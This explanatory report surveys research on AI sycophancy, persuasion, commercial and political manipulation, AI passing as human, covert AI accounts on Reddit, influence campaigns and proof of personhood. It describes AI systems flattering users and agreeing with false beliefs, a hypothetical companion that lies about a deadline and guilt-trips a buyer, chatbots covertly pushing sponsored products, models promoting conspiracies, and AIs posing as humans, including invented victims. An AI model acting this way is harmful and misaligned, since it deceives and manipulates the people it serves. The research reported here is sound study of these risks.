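Developers now pay more attention to sycophancy, but it is unclear how much they have reduced it. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model. These changes are sensible, but a promise to test does not show that sycophancy has fallen.

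The best recent measurement, reported by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in October 2026, shows that the problem persists. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. An earlier conversation containing someone else's personal details also raised such agreement, while a long, impersonal text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

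This is a problem for AI companions, which rely on sending the model a profile and past conversations to remember users. The test used synthetic users and messages written to provoke the behavior being measured, so the rates don't describe everyday chats. But each model received the same messages with and without the profile, so the comparison was otherwise fair.

None of these studies shows a trend, because none ran the same test on successive versions of a product. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked if it was sure, but that rate can't be compared with how often a chatbot gives bad advice about a quarrel. Even the results Cheng and colleagues published in March 2026 include GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT the month before.

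Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing chatbots during training for agreeing with false beliefs, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This remedy depends on software that can reliably detect such agreement, which is difficult when a reply implies agreement by leaving something out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from a more representative group of people and checking which kinds of claim the ratings reward. Neither remedy requires a cold chatbot, but both could reduce users' approval, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study approved of flattery. Companies could make their progress much easier to judge by publishing results from the same sycophancy test for every model they release, with and without the user's stored profile.

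## Can a conversational AI change what people believe and buy?

Chatbots can change people's minds, although a flattering one mostly confirms what its users already think. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes typically shifts political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. When researchers told a shopping chatbot to promote certain books, nearly three times as many people chose them as with an ordinary search engine. There is much less evidence on whether a bond with an AI companion adds to this influence.

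### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that her laptop is slow and asks whether to replace it. The companion's developer earns a commission on one brand. In one version, the companion explains that more memory would cost about $60 and might solve the problem, but that a new machine makes sense if she wants to edit video. It recommends the brand, mentions the commission and suggests two other brands to compare.

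In the other version, the companion doesn't mention the commission. It replies that she deserves something nice after the month she has had and falsely adds that the offer ends tonight. When she hesitates, it claims to be a little hurt that she doesn't trust it, much as some companions object when a user says goodbye.

She may buy the same laptop either way, and it may be a good one. The first version is persuasion, because it gives her reasons she can check and weigh. The second is manipulation, because it deceives her and uses her low mood and fondness for the companion to bypass her judgement.

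A purchase alone doesn't show whether or how the conversation influenced the buyer, so researchers need to look at the conversation as well as its result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

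The distinction is less clear when an AI argues with many factual claims and some are false. The listener is weighing reasons, as in honest persuasion, but some of the reasons are bad. Much of the research on AI persuasion involves conversations like this.

### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position in the average condition, and 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

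The researchers also tested what makes an AI more persuasive:

- **Facts:** Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.
- **Training:** The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies each time, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, and made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.
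- **Size:** Ten times as much computing power in training went with 1.6 points more persuasion.
- **Personal data:** Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics or initial opinion, added only 0.4 points on average.

The last result seems to conflict with a well-known experiment on personalised debate, which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2025. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Their 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reports that when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two people. For example, if a third of people would move towards a human opponent, about 48% would move towards GPT-4.

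Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the data made the difference, because two results can be nearly the same even when only one is significant. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues deserve more weight because they compared personalised and unpersonalised AI directly and with far more people. An AI can also learn what someone thinks during the conversation, which may be why having personal data in advance adds so little.

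Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, and it was 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers.

Much of that advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The comparison also covers only text conversations between strangers, where people can't use their voice, face or reputation.

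AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In the contest with canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. The petition research also found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a change in stated opinion is a poor guide to what someone will do.

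### Conspiracy theories

People who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so they are a hard test of whether AI can change minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with AI substantially reduced such beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 Americans, designed to find out why. Participants named a theory they believed and gave their reasons, and the AI replied with evidence against those reasons.

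In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100. It fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. About 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most believers therefore became less certain without giving up the theory.

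The first experiment removed possible causes one at a time. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument reduced belief by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. Shorter replies and presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a single message that answered the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

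The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about a theory they were unsure of and randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed to argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Standard GPT-4o promoted the theories almost as effectively.

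Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. However, participants got this correction straight away, and someone misled by a chatbot at home usually wouldn't.

### Does the truth persuade better?

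An AI can persuade without lying, but making it more persuasive may also make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of mostly accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

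The chatbots seem to make false claims mostly because they make so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A company trying to make a chatbot more persuasive could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

Listeners are unlikely to catch the errors. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that corrected them.

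Developers have more control over accuracy than listeners do. Costello and colleagues found that telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while it remained about as good at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These safeguards do little to stop someone who runs their own model without them.

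### Does a bond make the AI more persuasive?

A companion has advantages over a chatbot that someone meets once in a survey, because the user likes it, confides in it and will talk to it again. Messages between friends can be unusually persuasive, so a companion's messages might be too. But the evidence is thin, because none of the experiments here tests the same persuasive conversation with both a familiar companion and an unfamiliar AI.

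Experiments with single conversations give little support to the idea that friendliness makes an AI more persuasive. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for its flood barriers. An AI then argued against the experts. Some participants got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, and some got explanations based on their job or hobbies. Either change alone made the AI less persuasive than a plain, neutral version. With both changes, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

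Other experiments had similar results. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to inform people without trying to persuade them did much less to build rapport, yet it reduced conspiracy beliefs just as much. In the 2025 political experiments, models did worse than usual when told to use deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Friendliness may leave less room for evidence, or seem fake coming from a stranger.

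However, a few emojis and compliments are a poor substitute for a relationship of several months. Some studies have followed people over several weeks, but they don't isolate the effect of a bond. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed possible fake news with an AI, and their agreement with the AI rose over the month from 20.9% to 28.5% on the study's measure. They may have come to trust it more, but they may also have found it often right, or grown tired of arguing.

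*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of conversations between 770 Italian adults and an AI about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each participant had four weekly conversations and reported how far each one had changed their opinion. Because everyone had the same number of sessions and nobody got a deliberately warmer or colder AI, the data can't separate the effect of a growing relationship from the effect of hearing more arguments.

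The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth, and people relied slightly more on the warm versions than on the cold ones. This is some evidence that warmth increases influence, but relying on requested advice is different from being talked into something.

A user's bond with an AI companion may matter mainly because it keeps the user talking to it. Few people will spend 14 minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot outside a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues see this as a serious limit on AI persuasion in practice. Companion users already have long conversations by choice, so a companion would have many more chances to persuade them, even if each conversation were no more persuasive than one with an unfamiliar chatbot. The bond could also make each conversation more persuasive. Researchers could test this by having people use a companion for a month,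 then randomly assigning either that companion or a new character to make the same case to them.

### Romance fraud

Criminals already use relationships to persuade people in romance-baiting scams, winning someone's trust over weeks of messages and then steering them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking.

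In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. These jobs consist largely of writing messages, which AI can do. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper, and gangs left the final request for money to their most experienced people.

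The researchers also ran a small trial in which 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed that both were human, but one was an AI. At the end, they reported more trust in the AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI, compared with about four (18%) for the human.

The trial shows that an AI can pass as a person and win trust over a week of texting, at least with some people. It gives only a rough idea of how the AI would compare with real scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have appealed to more people. Installing a free app for a friendly stranger in a university study also takes much less trust than handing over one's savings.

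The trial doesn't show that the relationship caused people to comply, because nobody received the request on the first day. The AI also falsely claimed to be human. Companion users know they are talking to an AI, and people tend to feel less close to a partner once they know it is one.

### Advertising and product recommendations

ChatGPT is most likely to show ads when people ask for product recommendations, and does so in 10% to 14% of those sessions, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). Such requests made up only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

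People can ignore an ad much more easily when it sits beside an answer than when it is the answer itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared several kinds of promotion in two experiments. They randomly made one in five books in a catalogue "sponsored" and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. Afterwards, they asked the readers whether anything had seemed biased and which books the system had favoured.

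| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

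(The last column counts people who noticed no bias as zero.)

Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little effect, but telling the chatbot to recommend them had a very large one. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, presumably because the chatbot had to push less hard. Few people noticed the hidden pitch, and it still worked better than placement alone.

The experiment is better evidence of what a company could do if it let sponsors influence the answers themselves than of the effect of ChatGPT's current ads. Those ads appear below the answer, so they are more like the placement conditions, and the 61.2% figure isn't an estimate of their effect. Choosing a free book is also a low-stakes decision, and people are probably harder to sway about a car.

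Many models would follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much after a gentle nudge from the company running the chatbot. Users can protect themselves with a short request, such as asking for a table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten openly available models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. But people who don't suspect anything have little reason to make such a request.

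None of these shopping experiments used a companion that people already knew. A recommendation from a familiar companion might be more persuasive because it seems to come from a friend, or users might resent a friend who tries to sell them things.

### Do people resist, discount or forget it?

A common objection is that people aren't so easily led, because they resist persuasion when they notice it, discount advice from a source that profits from it, and soon forget most of what they hear. The evidence is strongest for the claim about forgetting, at least for political opinions.

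Knowing that an AI will try to persuade them seems to protect people a little. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The difference wasn't statistically reliable, but the experiment could only detect a reduction of more than half in the AI's effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation offers some protection. These findings are compatible if warnings weaken persuasion but don't come close to stopping it.

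Commercial motives can put people off too. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research in which people would pay less for products recommended by an AI than by a human when there were clear signs of a profit motive. Yet the labels and warning in the book experiment reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People may see a label without connecting it to the friendly advice beside it.

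Learning afterwards which books were sponsored didn't change many minds either. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. The small drop could mean that the chatbot had helped people find something they liked, or that people don't like to admit they were steered.

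The effects of political persuasion fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had also fallen, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on charitable giving had disappeared when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

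Conspiracy beliefs are an exception. In the 2024 experiments, the reduction in belief was about as large after two months as on the first day, possibly because the AI answered each believer's own reasons and those answers remained convincing, whereas people keep hearing both sides of a political argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that changes in moral judgements lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

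It matters less that a persuasive effect fades if someone acts on it straight away. A person who buys a laptop, transfers money or votes on the day of the conversation can't undo it when the effect wears off. A companion could also return to the subject every few days. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

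## What do AI agents do to trust between people?

People often can't tell an AI from a person in a short text chat. Companion users have chosen to talk to an AI, but someone who meets one on a dating app or in an online debate may not know it is an AI. People also tend to think less of someone they suspect of using AI to write to them, even when the suspicion is wrong. There is little evidence yet on whether AI agents have reduced trust between people in general.

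### Telling an AI from a person

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran this test with modern language models and first reported the results in 2025. Judges chatted with both partners for five minutes on a split screen. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time. A replication with 15-minute conversations also found that models could pass.

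Those results depended on instructions to play an introverted student who was into internet culture. Without those instructions, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. An assistant with its usual manner is therefore fairly easy to spot, but anyone who wants to deceive people can write a persona in a few minutes. Both models are now old, and newer ones are probably at least as good at passing as human.

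*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could spot the AI more often than the human judges had in 557 pairs of conversations from the same experiments. The judges had been right in 55% of these pairs, but in only 40% when the AI had a persona, which is worse than guessing. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the AI had a persona. Longer conversations weren't consistently easier to judge, and people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them.

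The judges knew that one partner was an AI and were trying to catch it. People who suspect nothing would probably do worse, although they may have weeks to notice something odd.

Cloned voices are convincing too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was an AI clone of the speaker, the median participant answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, participants identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time.

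These figures may overstate the danger of a call that fakes a relative's voice, because the participants didn't know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have a much more detailed sense of how a partner or close friend sounds, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. But a frightened parent on a bad phone line may be easier to fool than someone listening in a lab.

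### Messages written with AI

People also use AI to help write messages to each other. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that when senders disclose this help, recipients tend to see the message as low-effort and insincere. Users of AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships.

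Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested two explanations. Readers might treat AI help as a sign that the sender is cold, or they might simply learn less about the sender from the message. In two experiments with 399 people, participants imagined receiving a message from someone, in some cases with a note that AI had helped to write it. In the first experiment, they rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send it. The researchers then calculated

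warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no clue to the sender's character. Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give 0.8, so that message is fairly good evidence of warmth.

Without the note, an apology was stronger evidence of warmth, and a message blaming the recipient was stronger evidence of coldness. In the second experiment, the note made people who apologised or said thank you seem less warm, but not people who boasted or blamed. This supports the second explanation. AI help seems to hide the sender's character, which hurts kind people most and may even help unkind ones.

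The penalty can be much smaller when people have money at stake. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,637 people based on a trust game. One player decides how many points to send to another, who receives triple that number and decides how many to return. Beforehand, the second player wrote a message to win the first player's trust, either alone or with software that suggested how to continue the text.

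In the first experiment, AI help did not significantly change how many points people sent, whether or not they knew about it. In the second, messages written without AI earned very slightly more points. Ratings of trust were the same in both. Because AI users spent less time writing, they gained more trust per minute.

The two sets of results may differ because the messages served different purposes. A player who wants points needs to sound reliable, and the first player will never deal with them again. An apology is supposed to show that the sender has thought about what they did, which is harder to believe if software wrote it. But Khadpe and colleagues' participants were judging imaginary people, so readers may also care less about AI help in real life than they say.

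Dating messages are probably more like the apology, because people use them to judge what a stranger is like. In a 2025 survey by Match Group, which owns Tinder, and researchers affiliated with the Kinsey Institute, 26% of American singles said they used AI to enhance their dating lives. That could range from choosing a photo to having AI write whole conversations, a practice the press calls "chatfishing". A 2026 study of what it calls the "Cyrano effect" found that users saw AI as a way to express their true selves, while recipients who discovered the AI use felt deceived.

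Both could be right. Someone who is shy in writing may come across more accurately with an AI's help, and a match who meets them will soon find out what they are like. The risk of deception is greater when the AI supplies the humour or patience that the match is looking for, and greater still when the relationship stays online, as in romance scams.

### AI accounts that pretend to be people

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran 34 accounts that posted more than 1,500 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For some comments, a model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The system then generated 16 possible replies, had a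 language model pick the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay.

Many of the accounts used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments that the moderators released, and found that 43% included a claim to a personal identity, such as a profession, nationality or experience. The researchers who ran the accounts said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it.

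The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards, and told the forum on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended the project, calling its risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, according to 404 Media. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers then decided not to publish.

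In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Live Science, based on the awards users give to comments that change their minds. These awards are public gestures and may not reflect a lasting change of opinion. Each AI comment was also selected as the best of 16 drafts, while the human comments were not. The experiment is better evidence about detection, because a small team ran fake personas for four months in a forum full of argumentative readers, and neither the moderators nor Reddit stopped it.

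Governments and firms for hire do this too, though AI often plays a smaller part than headlines suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators set up a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that much of what it published seemed to be their own research.

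The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but they also made fake leaked documents with it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes their most successful stunt. By their own account, they posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events on Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. Polish media covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

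The Iranian campaign relied more on AI writing. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to a finding cited by NPR. But the campaign's social media comments drew few likes or replies. In June, OpenAI had likewise found no evidence that a China-linked campaign against American data centres spread beyond its own accounts.

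In these cases, the fakes that spread furthest relied on people's trust in a school or a publication, while anonymous comments mostly went unread. But OpenAI can report only on campaigns that used its models and were caught, and undetected campaigns might look quite different. The Russian operators also sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

### Agents that act for someone

An agent can also deal with other people openly, or at least without posing as an invented person. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, which phoned businesses to make bookings and said "um" like a human caller. Critics objected that the staff who answered didn't know they were talking to software, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. OpenAI's Operator, released in 2025, could book through websites, often with no person on the other end. Some companions now do similar jobs, such as the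 one that wrote to its user's pen pals without showing her the letters.

There is much less evidence on how people respond to these agents than on how they respond to AI-written messages. The trust game suggests that people won't much mind agents in simple transactions. A restaurant, for example, mainly needs to know that someone will turn up. But booking by phone used to take a few minutes, which discouraged people from booking five tables and choosing one later. If agents make booking effortless, restaurants may trust bookings less and ask for more deposits, even from people who still phone.

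Negotiation raises a harder problem, because the other side needs to know whether the agent's promises bind its owner. If a seller's agent accepts an offer on a used car and the seller then says the agent made a mistake, the buyer can't tell whether that's true or the seller has changed their mind. Research on AI-suggested replies has found that AI can act as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame when a conversation goes wrong. Purcell and colleagues note that this can restore trust between the two people. People could also abuse this by letting an agent haggle rudely or make false claims and then blaming the software.

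### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts discussed the agents' own consciousness or declared humanity obsolete, and a group of agents founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called Moltbook the very early stages of the singularity.

People were heavily involved in Moltbook. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could pass as AI there, just as AI accounts had passed as people on Reddit.

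Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two apart by timing. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person can make an agent post at any moment. Li therefore calculated how irregular each agent's posting was:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

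Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six kinds of viral content, such as claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, the irregularity of its posting is about √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time would score 0.71 and be left out of the autonomous group, even if no human had intervened. Under this simple model, an agent would need to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to qualify. The model never gives a score above 1, so the human-influenced classification is more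 reliable, but an agent could also end up in that group because its computer was switched off for a weekend.

An accidental test gave the method some support. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular agents had attentive owners, but it doesn't quite show that the owners dictated the posts.

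Other research treats Moltbook as a society of agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found statistical patterns like those in human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and enforced community norms, but had little real dialogue with one another. If people were directing many of the agents, some of the resemblance to human forums may come from the people.

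The main lesson for trust is that AI agents can obscure who is responsible for a message. Joel Finkelstein, who directs the Network Contagion Research Institute, told Axios (2026) that people can plant behaviour through agents, let it spread and "shift blame onto the system". Someone who reads a threat or a scam on a network where agents post can't tell whether a person meant it.

### How doubt spreads to real people

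A reader who can't tell which messages are AI-written has to trust all of them a little less. Suppose a reader would be 80% sure that the sender of an apology is a warm person if they knew the sender wrote it alone, and 60% sure if they knew an AI helped. If they think both are equally likely, they will be about 70% sure. A sender who wrote the apology alone loses ten percentage points because other people use AI, and a sender who used AI gains ten.

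*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023) provides the best evidence that suspicion itself does harm. Researchers had 219 pairs chat through an app and randomly gave some people "smart replies", short suggested responses that they could send with a tap. Partners who actually used the suggestions sent more positive messages, and people felt better about them. But people thought less of partners they suspected of using the suggestions. The experiment didn't randomise suspicion, so part of this result may come from people suspecting partners they already disliked.

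Suspicion of AI use seems to matter most where AI and human writing are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines how Amazon reviewers voice such suspicions, describes earlier experiments in which people distrusted AI-written text mainly when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human texts. Researchers call this the "Replicant Effect". It suggests that distrust could shrink if nearly everyone used AI, though people would then also learn less about each other from their writing.

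People have begun to doubt communities that may be genuine. In the comments on Retraction Watch's article about the Zurich experiment, one reader described a small Reddit group about a video game whose members they knew well. Another advised them to check who they were talking to, because Reddit was "basically 95% bots". There was no evidence for that number, but a user who believes it has little reason to argue in good faith with anyone there.

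Detection software can add to the problem. When GPTZero classified single conversations, without a human one for comparison, its accuracy was 77%. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are AI, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. It would flag about 39 of the AI accounts and 215 of the people, so roughly 85% of the flagged accounts would be human. A moderator could use it to choose which accounts to review, but banning every flagged account would remove far more people than bots.

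None of this shows that people trust each other less than they did before chatbots. Showing that would take surveys or experiments that follow the same communities for years, and many other things affect trust over that time.

### Would labels help?

Labels would let readers stop guessing whether AI was used, but they put honest writers at a disadvantage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who had already suspected it. Writers who hide their AI use lose that trust only if they are caught. In Purcell and colleagues' games, disclosure did almost no harm, so labels may work better on sales messages than on love letters.

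A label also has to show how much the AI did, because correcting the spelling in a condolence note is different from generating the whole note. This may not be much of a problem in practice, since most AI users in the trust game took either very few or nearly all of their words from the software. However, legal duties to disclose AI mostly apply to systems that talk to people directly, and don't seem to cover someone who sends an AI-drafted message as their own.

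People who intend to deceive won't label their AI content. Reddit's r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI comments, and the Zurich team knowingly broke the rule. If most honest users label theirs, readers may trust unlabelled fakes more.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood works the other way round, by certifying people instead of labelling AI. In a version that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, called personhood credentials, an issuer such as a government checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person then holds a secret number on their phone. To open an account, the phone combines the secret with the website's name and scrambles the result:

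account code = scramble(secret, website)

A person always gets the same code on a given website, so they can't open a hundred accounts there. They get a different code on every other website, and nobody can work out the secret from a code, so companies can't use the codes to link a person's accounts. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the phone show that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing which credential.

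The weak point for privacy is the first step, when the issuer must check that nobody registers twice. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb. It says that it doesn't keep the images and stores only encrypted fragments of a code derived from them. Spain still ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court told it to delete what it had collected there. If iris data leaks, people can't replace it as they would a password. World also gave people cryptocurrency for signing up, which makes it less clear that those who needed the money consented freely.

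Checking passports avoids the iris scan, but it excludes people without documents and gives the credential issuer a list of applicants. A government that issues credentials could also refuse them to its critics. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would use outside services to check that users are human, and that it didn't want to know who they were. Anonymity matters a great deal on a site where people discuss things like abuse or debt under false names, and users would have to trust the outside service to protect it.

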